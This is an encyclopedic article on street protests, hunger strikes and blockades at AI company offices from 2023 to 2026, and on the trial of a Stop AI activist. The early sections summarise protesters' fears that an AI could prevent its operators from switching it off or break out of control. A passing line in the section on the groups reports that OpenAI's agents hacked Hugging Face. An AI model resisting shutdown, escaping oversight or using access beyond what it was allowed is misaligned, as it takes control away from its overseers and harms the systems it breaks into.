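# Street protests and hunger strikes at AI company offices

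## Who protests at AI offices and what they ask for

Since May 2023, activists have rallied, marched, blocked doors and fasted outside the offices of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their usual targets are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in London. Nearly all of the protesters want the companies to stop or slow the development of more capable systems, but they disagree about the remedy and whether to break the law to achieve it. The crowds are small. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported that about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of all three companies in July 2026.

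### The danger as the protesters see it

The protesters' central fear is superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They argue that developers train AI systems to pursue goals but cannot be sure those goals match what people want. In a weak system a mismatch is a nuisance, because someone can notice it and switch the system off, but a system that plans better than its operators could stop them from doing so. Morgan (2026), reporting on the San Francisco activists for UnHerd, gives the standard illustration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a powerful machine told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates humanity in the process. The activist Guido Reichstadter pointed out to Morgan that the machine need not be conscious.

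By 2026 many protesters were focusing on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. They feared the systems would improve faster than anyone could check them. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who organises marches, gave this as his reason for wanting a pause, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

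The case for a complete stop depends largely on how many chances people would get to correct a mistake. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports on a picnic in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, where Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, agreed that safety is an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, disagreed because he thinks a superhuman system would have to break out only once. If Gunasekaran is right, companies can learn from their failures as other industries do, and the case for a complete stop weakens, though she still favours international cooperation to slow the race.

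Company leaders have themselves said the risk is real. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The web page for Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* collects remarks from September 2026, including a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the pace at which companies improve their models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. This is his personal estimate, and the campaign chose it to support its case.

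Morgan notes that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what form it would take, and that some worry more about people misusing AI in war or to spread disease. Activists also disagree about timing. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group Stop AI, asked activists to drop the claim that AI may kill everyone by 2027. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a London marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence said he doubted current models had anything like catastrophic capabilities, but had come because they were improving so quickly.

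### The groups

People who worry about AI catastrophe have mostly worked from the inside, in jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* PauseAI chose public protest instead. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Its name came from a Future of Life Institute open letter that March, which called for a pause in AI development. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed the letter. The institute, a non-profit, is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

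PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The leading companies passed that threshold long ago. The group's 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, drops the threshold and asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty.

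PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. In 2024 its leaders were not considering even sit-ins or encampments near AI offices, according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, which summarizes a Wired report. By October 2026 the PauseAI confederation had groups in 17 countries. Volunteer sign-ups had doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and they reached 681 in the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Those figures come from Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian article, and they suggest that alarming news attracts volunteers at least as well as any protest does.

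PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and used to work on wild-animal welfare. She described her goal as "democratic change through democratic means". Her group vets its volunteers, demonstrates on Capitol Hill and meets members of Congress.

Elmore also played a part in the creation of Stop AI, the most disruptive group. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had met through PauseAI, and both favoured civil disobedience, meaning deliberate, open and nonviolent law-breaking for a political end, usually with acceptance of arrest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They founded Stop AI in 2024. The group demands a permanent and binding international ban on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained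 doors shut.

Neither founder is still in the group. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. Five people shared the leadership in April 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser, told Morgan that the group now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses as well as extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom."

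Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, asks for much less. It wants the chief executive of every major AI company to make a conditional pause pledge, a public promise to pause if the main competitors do the same. Its protests so far have been marches. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 people attended the one in March 2026, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Press accounts sometimes omit the condition that competitors also pause. Futurism, for example, described the March rally as a call for "a complete stop to AI development". The same article lists among the marchers members of QuitGPT, a grassroots group named for the idea of giving up ChatGPT.

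In Britain, Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug around the turn of 2026. The group wants citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people, to have legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Climate campaigns have often demanded such assemblies, usually with little success, according to Transformer. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. It advocates direct action, and its members interrupt industry events. It also worked with the law-abiding PauseAI to organise a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people at its peak.

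The US campaign Irreplaceable has the widest reach but is the least closely tied to AI offices. Its partners in the "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October 2026 included the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. Protests took place in more than 50 cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that organisers wanted companies to stop developing new AI until ordinary people have a bigger say in decisions about it, a share of the money it makes and better protection from its dangers. One rally was outside OpenAI's headquarters, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes a protest that sought regulation from Congress.

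### From rally to hunger strike

The tactics can be roughly ranked by their risk to the protester. The least risky is a rally held in one place with whatever permission the city requires. Next is a march, which passes several addresses and may hold up traffic, as the London march briefly did near King's Cross.

Some protesters also disrupt events. In autumn 2026, four Pull the Plug activists interrupted a London hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They unfurled a banner, shouted until staff wrestled them out, and posted the video on Instagram. The interruption lasted moments, and its main purpose was to produce the video.

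Protesters blockade a site by closing an entrance with their bodies or chains, and occupy it by going inside. Both usually involve trespass or obstruction, and so lead to arrest. Reichstadter and another Stop AI member faced charges over protests at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. Police arrested protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that earlier that month about 100 people climbed into a Microsoft data-centre construction site in the Netherlands and hung banners.

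Hunger strikes belong at the top of the ladder because of what the striker risks, even though fasting on a pavement need not break any law and doesn't keep employees from work. They put pressure on a company mainly through its reputation. Callender, who began a fast outside Anthropic in November 2026, said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Reichstadter had fasted there for 30 days in 2025, after leaving Stop AI, while Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London.

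The groups' own rules prohibit violence. After a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

### What each demand would require

Stop AI's ban would have no end date, and only governments could make it binding. Most of these groups use "pause" to mean a halt to training more capable systems, with existing ones left in use. PauseAI does not expect any single company or country to begin a pause because, as it explains in its *Theory of Change*, whoever builds the most powerful systems first stands to gain money or power, and anyone who stops alone gives that up. The group therefore wants a treaty, and cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. So when PauseAI protests at a company's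 office, the company is largely a proxy target, which protesters confront mainly to influence someone else.

The conditional pause pledge is meant to get round the same competition without waiting for governments. A chief executive who signs it has to pause only if rivals do too. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Trazzi told the July marchers. The group's demand says the rivals must pause "credibly", so someone would have to verify that they had stopped. That would be difficult because, as Tom's Hardware points out, training is physically invisible and needs only data centres with the right hardware. A treaty would face the same problem.

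Some protesters want to stop one kind of research. Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI, a group that rallied outside Anthropic on the day of its stock-market debut, called for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*. Callender made broader demands during his hunger strike. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that he told Anthropic to stop RSI, to stop training AI altogether and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He listed eight conditions in all and said he would end the strike if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

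Other protesters ask for things that would leave frontier AI largely unaffected. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that an organiser in Colorado wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres. Students in Florida marched against AI surveillance. In New York, demonstrators objected to immigration authorities and the police using AI, and some speakers and marchers elsewhere have raised military uses and lost jobs. A company could cancel a military contract, or a county could refuse a data centre, without delaying the next model by much. These causes bring in people who would not march about superintelligence, but they also make it harder to say what would count as a concession.

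### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts call for a pause in an open letter |
| May 2023 | PauseAI forms in Utrecht and holds its first protest in Brussels |
| 2024 | Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI after the split over law-breaking |
| February 2025 | Stop AI protests at OpenAI's headquarters lead to criminal charges |
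| September 2025 | Reichstadter fasts outside Anthropic, and Trazzi outside Google DeepMind |
| November 2025 | OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat |
| February 2026 | Pull the Plug and PauseAI march past AI offices in London |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco |
| April 2026 | An attacker targets Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters |
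| 11 July 2026 | About 400 people march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco |
| 20 October 2026 | The "Freeze AI Now" walkout reaches more than 50 US cities |
| 19 November 2026 | Protesters rally in San Francisco and New York as Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 23 November 2026 | Callender starts posting daily updates on his fast outside Anthropic |
| 2 December 2026 | Callender reaches the tenth day of his fast, by the count of Pho |

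## Lawful demonstrations at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The biggest protests at AI offices have been legal. In June 2025 PauseAI asked Google DeepMind to keep a promise it had made about safety testing. In 2026 marchers in London and San Francisco asked chief executives to support a pause. By the autumn they were appealing to a mayor, Congress and the presidents of the United States and China, often while still protesting outside OpenAI.

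### What Google promised in Seoul

The promise dates from 2024, when Google, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI based its case on two of them. Under commitment I, companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they agree to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

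The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. They also promised to be open about how they carry out safety evaluations, but Fortune (2025) pointed out an exception for information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company that relies on the exception should still share the details with its home government, which for Google is the US. Commitment VIII is stricter than it looks, though, because a company that refuses to say whether it uses outside testers breaks it, even though a company that uses none can comply by saying so.

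### What Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks, but published nothing about safety tests that day. Developers normally put that information in a model card, which describes how they built and tested a model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. But by then the company had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

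The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was eight pages long according to TIME and six according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). It had only a short section on safety and nothing about outside testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results for particular tests. There it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking, and mentioned unnamed third-party testers. A longer report followed in late June. According to PauseAI, none of these documents named the testers or disclosed whether a government was among them.

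### The mock trial in King's Cross

On Monday 30 June, PauseAI members held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its offices in Handyside Street, near King's Cross. The group had advertised the protest as its biggest to date, with more than 100 people. Transformer later put the turnout at a few dozen.

PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of commitment I, because the first safety report came weeks after the public could use the model. It also accused Google of breaking commitment VIII outright, because in April the company would not tell Fortune whether Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had been involved. The complaint about lateness is open to dispute, because Google maintained that it had tested the model before release, as commitment I requires, and the passages PauseAI quoted set no deadline for publishing the results. Google's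 silence about government testing is much harder to excuse, since Fortune had asked a direct question.

In *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would rule out Doshi's "experimental" defence. It also demanded that Google publish a timetable for future safety reports and, for every release, name the agencies and outside experts who tested the model, with the dates. All three demands concern disclosure, and none would have required Google to stop training a new model.

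PauseAI acknowledged that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that a company which ignores its commitments while the risks are low will be hard to hold to them later. The protesters outside were blunter, and a passerby could easily have missed that the protest was about a publication schedule. Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, quoted Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia to warn Londoners that AI would kill them and their children.

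### The open letter and Google's reply

PauseAI UK took the same three demands to politicians. Volunteers emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports gave 60 signatories, but the published list has 63. They sat in both houses of Parliament and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and included two bishops, the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, the Green Siân Berry and a former defence secretary. The letter left out PauseAI's stated ultimate goal, a moratorium on frontier AI, which would probably have narrowed the range of people willing to sign.

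To illustrate the signatories' case, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked TIME's readers to imagine a car maker that put a vehicle on the road and invited public feedback when the brakes failed.

Google could fairly have complained that PauseAI had singled it out. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because it was nearby. Elon Musk's company xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

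Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. A spokesperson told Fortune and TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. The company also gave TIME some of the testers' names it had withheld in April: the institute and the testing firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It then admitted that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release on 25 March, so government testers had no chance to influence the decision to release it. Google had never promised them that chance, but by staying silent earlier it had kept the public from knowing that they didn't have it.

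Google changed one practice that autumn, giving the institute access to its next leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK believes the letter was part of the reason. The timing fits, and the letter had asked about this, but nobody outside Google can say whether it would have done so without the letter. Journalists had been criticising Google's secrecy since April, and the institute presumably wanted earlier access for its own purposes. On the other two demands, Google's statements to Fortune and TIME contained no new definition of deployment and no timetable for safety reports.

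### Asking chief executives to back a pause

Marchers in 2026 asked for much more than disclosure. On 28 February, marchers in London called on the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they supported a pause. They walked from OpenAI's office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people, and Transformer estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, the co-organiser, claimed 500 for the whole day, including the discussion after the march.

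Hassabis had already said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. PauseAI wanted these non-binding statements as a first step towards binding international regulation. It also complained that the British government had not passed a new AI law or even held a consultation. Neither PauseAI nor Transformer reported a reply from any of the companies.

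Three weeks later, on 21 March, Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI with a similar request. The marchers wanted Amodei to commit publicly to pausing development, on the group's usual condition that competitors do the same. The coverage again includes no answer. Futurism and Trazzi both put attendance at nearly 200, and Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

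The group's next march, on 11 July, started at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street bridge to Anthropic and finished at Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its turnout figure from the San Francisco Chronicle, Financial Express reported about 400 protesters, and Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reported "hundreds". None of the three companies appears to have responded.

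Trazzi led chants aimed at Altman and Amodei that day, although the two chief executives could only lobby for what he now demanded. According to the Chronicle, Stop the AI Race wanted an international agreement to temporarily halt work on more powerful frontier models in both the United States and China. Researchers who had been making models more capable would move to narrower applications or to safety. Aleesa Carbo, an AI safety researcher and student at Johns Hopkins University, told the paper that demonstrations alone might not be enough, but she hoped they would encourage people to contact their elected representatives.

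### The autumn turn towards governments

On 17 September, dozens of people joined a Stop the AI Race march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco's City Hall. Africanews reported in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* that they urged the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the city's Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. It is not obvious what a city could do about AI training under such a declaration. The marchers also wanted a global treaty, and they asked OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit and campaign for international limits.

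The organisers timed the protest well. Dreamforce, a business technology conference held next to Anthropic's office, had brought about 43,000 people to the city, and both Altman and Amodei were among the speakers. But Trazzi's complaint was mostly about the US government, which he said had rebuffed industry leaders when they asked it to regulate AI. Amodei had himself called for a slowdown that month. A demand that chief executives speak up loses some of its force once they have begun to do so, so it made sense to press the government.

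Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August to push for federal legislation. The group's "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October was aimed at Congress, but the San Francisco rally took place outside OpenAI, where KQED counted about two dozen people. The speakers included Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race.

On 14 November, Trazzi's group held its fourth demonstration since March. About 150 people outside OpenAI called on Presidents Trump and Xi, who were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following Thursday, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. This demand was closer to Stop AI's position than the temporary halt Trazzi's group had sought in July. Organisers arranged rallies in about 20 other cities on the same day, according to *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an AFP report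 in La Nación. As a model, the protesters could point to a draft agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had published in May. The institute's president, Nate Soares, joined the rally in Washington.

Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the San Francisco protest, explained the change to AFP in remarks carried by the Greek news site Enikos. He said that OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would if only the United States did. If he is right, a promise from one chief executive may not help, and a national law may not either. In Paris, where about 100 people marched, Clémence Peyrot of Pause IA, the French PauseAI group, went further, telling AFP that people cannot trust companies to guarantee their safety.

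By then, protesters were using OpenAI's headquarters mainly as a stand-in for the two presidents, neither of whom was in San Francisco. The office gave them a recognisable place to gather, within sight of people who build the technology. A week later, on the weekend of 21 and 22 November, hundreds of people joined a PauseAI UK march in London with the same theme, calling for a moratorium and international regulation, according to Yeni Şafak.

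### The arrests on 19 November

Stop AI held a singing demonstration outside Anthropic's headquarters on Tuesday 17 November, two days before the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The offering, the largest in history, raised about $81 billion. The local radio station KALW reported in *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) that Anthropic did not immediately reply to its request for comment.

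Police arrested four people at each of two separate sit-ins that day, one in New York and one in San Francisco, but news accounts differ on where the arrests took place. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, a summary of a Guardian article, mentions detentions only in New York. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports about four arrests in San Francisco.

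In San Francisco the day began with a lawful rally for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). At noon members of Stop AI began a separate protest and sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance, where Guido Reichstadter, the group's co-founder, spoke through a megaphone. Police arrested four of the protesters at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and issued citations, according to Katsuyama. The Guardian's count of the crowd dates from 11:00, an hour before the blockade, which probably explains why the summary mentions no arrests in San Francisco.

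In New York, a coalition of socialist, environmental and social justice groups gathered at nine in the morning outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square. After the opening-bell ceremony, a smaller group scuffled with security guards and sat down at the entrance. Police warned them several times, then removed four people, according to Metrotoday's *Anthropic debutta in Borsa, fuori dal Nasdaq scatta la protesta* (2026).

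Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon spoke at the first San Francisco rally. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over the direction of its work, and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to pursue RSI, and IBTimes UK reported that he also wanted it to lobby governments and coordinate with other companies for a complete ban. In an interview that ran in The Standard as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he also called AI "a political problem now, not a technical problem" and said only political action would slow the companies. Protesters at both San Francisco rallies told Katsuyama they hoped the new Congress would find bipartisan support for regulation.

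Anthropic had already conceded part of the protesters' case in the prospectus for its share offering, where it acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. It also discussed policy changes meant to keep people in control of the process. This position falls well short of a ban, because a company could still carry out recursive self-improvement under supervision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, feared that a public listing would increase the pressure on Anthropic to stay ahead of its rivals. David Krueger, of the non-profit Evitable, doubted that the demonstration would have much influence on Anthropic's staff, some of whom he thought had become too accepting of the company's approach.

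### Turnout over the year

The table sets the 2026 events side by side. A dash means that the coverage gives no separate figure from the organisers.

| Date and city | Route or place | Organisers' count | Press count | Whom the protesters addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, London | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Google | Over 300, or 500 over the whole day | 300 at the peak | Chief executives, British government |
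| 21 March, San Francisco | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Chief executives |
| 11 July, San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | – | Over 200 to about 400 | Chief executives, national governments |
| 17 September, San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | – | Dozens | Mayor and supervisors, national governments, AI company staff |
| 20 October, San Francisco | OpenAI | – | About two dozen | Congress |
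| 14 November, San Francisco | OpenAI | – | About 150 | Presidents Trump and Xi |
| 19 November, San Francisco | Anthropic | – | About three dozen by 11:00, later over 100 | US government, Anthropic |
| 19 November, New York | Nasdaq, Times Square | – | About 30 | US government, AI companies |
| 21–22 November, London | Not reported | – | Hundreds | National governments |

In February Miller said that each protest PauseAI held was bigger than the last. There is no proper count for November, so nobody can tell whether that was still true in London. It was not true in San Francisco, where attendance peaked in July and fell to dozens in September. The day of the week accounts for some of this, since the marches in March and July and the treaty rally in November were all on Saturdays, while the smaller protests in September and October fell on working days. By the autumn the organisers were also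 spreading their supporters across rallies in many cities on the same date.

### One route, several demands

The London march in February brought together two camps that have often disagreed. PauseAI campaigns mainly about the future risk of extinction, while Pull the Plug is more concerned with harm that AI is already doing. Pull the Plug's co-founder, Frieda Lurken, told Transformer that both sides had good points and that campaigners did not have to choose between them.

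The marchers' complaints varied. One woman, part of a trio of picture-book authors and illustrators, had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Many brought up data centres and their water use. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech about corporate power that hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted that it did not trust technology companies with people's jobs, data or children. Others had come because they feared extinction. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they disagreed about plenty but agreed on the need to slow down.

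That works well as a chant but less well as a demand. Even if every chief executive had agreed to the pause, existing models would stay in use, so the illustrators would still be competing with today's image generators, and police forces could go on using today's surveillance software. Companies might build fewer data centres, but those already running would still need water and power.

Other marchers' proposals might not satisfy PauseAI either. A musician named Andy suggested to Transformer that people should need a licence to use AI, granted only for legitimate purposes. This would prevent a lot of frivolous image generation, but a laboratory licensed for scientific research might still be able to continue the work that most frightens PauseAI.

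The coalition's breadth does help it attract more people. Most of the marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models, so the organisers had evidently reached people who do not normally keep up with AI news. The group Social Change Lab has found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, which suggests that a campaign confined to superintelligence would miss many potential supporters.

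When a protest takes in many causes, its demand becomes less clear. PauseAI avoided that problem in June 2025 by making three requests of Google DeepMind, and anyone could check whether the company had met them. At the October walkout, by contrast, people outside OpenAI carried signs about water and unelected technology companies while a speaker from Stop the AI Race addressed them.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, the New York and San Francisco protests again had largely separate aims. The New York protesters wanted a freeze on "reckless" AI development and no bailout if the AI boom collapses, according to Common Dreams' *Stop the Tech Oligarchs*. They were particularly worried that pension funds would buy Anthropic's shares and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses. Metrotoday cautioned that a listing does not lead every pension fund to buy immediately, since the index provider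 FTSE Russell still had to decide whether the shares met its criteria. The first rally in San Francisco concentrated on banning RSI, which would not protect pensions and might well lower Anthropic's share price.

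## Blockades of OpenAI's offices and the trials that followed

Between September 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI blocked a road or a doorway at OpenAI's San Francisco offices at least four times. They wanted to slow the company down and to explain themselves to a jury. No jury heard their case until 2026, and by then only one of the three defendants, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, was on trial. The jury convicted her.

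### From the road to the doors

On 12 September 2024, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the founders of Stop AI, blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street. They blocked the entrance to the company's office at 575 Florida Street on 24 September and 21 October. The dates and addresses come from Stop AI's notice about the two men's trial, which was then due to start on 6 January 2025. The group expected a delay of a few weeks, but both men were still waiting for a trial at the end of 2025.

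They had already decided to use the necessity defence, the legal claim that breaking a law was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The harm they feared was that OpenAI's technology "could kill everyone".

Stop AI was a small group, and most of its members had once lived together in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had moved from Seattle to found the group, and Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. In June 2022, Reichstadter had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, according to UnHerd (2026). Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

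The group went back to Third Street on Saturday 22 February 2025, while the 2024 charges were still pending. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would lock the company's doors. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives, then put a steel chain through the handles of the front doors and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and several others sat down in front.

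OpenAI called 911. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). When the protesters refused, the officers cited them to appear in court and cut the chain from the door. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests, attributing the figure to the San Francisco Chronicle. Stop AI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest.

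The offices were closed that day, so the chain probably kept few researchers out. The protest worked better as publicity. Reichstadter later said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", and he counted the order for Sam Altman to testify among their results.

### The subpoena and Reichstadter's second arrest

By the autumn of 2025 Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were due to stand trial together for trespassing and other misdemeanours. They readily admitted that they had stopped OpenAI from doing business. They told reporters they were going to court to raise awareness, and Stop AI said it would be the first time ordinary jurors were asked about the threat of extinction from AI. A defendant who admits the act needs the necessity defence, because without it the jury decides only whether she committed the act.

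The defence wanted Altman as a witness. In early November, an investigator climbed on stage at a San Francisco theatre where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, held out an envelope and said he had a subpoena for Altman. The investigator worked for the city's Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. A spokesperson for the office said its investigators had already tried to serve the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

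Quartz reported that Altman would now have to appear, but his lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. She also issued an arrest warrant for Kirchner, who had failed to turn up and has since disappeared.

By then a stay-away order from the court barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. On Wednesday 3 December he announced on X that he would protest there anyway, and on Thursday police arrested him outside the headquarters. The trial was due to begin on Friday, but the court moved it to 29 January, and Reichstadter stayed in the county jail without bond.

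Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that a judge quashed the subpoena of Altman that same month. Kaufmyn said she and her lawyers hoped to issue it again if the court allowed the necessity defence. Nothing suggests that they succeeded. Neither the District Attorney's account of the trial nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions testimony from Altman, which reporters would be very unlikely to leave out.

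### Kaufmyn stands trial alone

Kaufmyn learned on a Thursday that she had to appear in court the following week. An hour before she was due there, about 20 members of Stop AI, most of them wearing red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Reichstadter, who was out of jail by then, also spoke, but he was not on trial with her.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days. She said she was not worried and was "just focused on getting the message out". In the 1980s, there were enough blockaders of the Livermore weapons laboratory to bargain over their sentences from jail, which a single defendant could not do.

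The prosecution's evidence showed the chain, the padlock and the people sitting in front of the door, and that the police had offered them somewhere else to protest. Kaufmyn disputed almost none of this. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, intended to argue necessity, and the defence called Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years about the dangers of AI.

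On 9 June 2026, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, each under the California Penal Code.

| Count | Section | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing staff or customers at a business open to the public, and refusing to leave when asked |
| Trespass with intent to interfere | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct or harm a lawful business there |
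| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful in a violent or tumultuous way |
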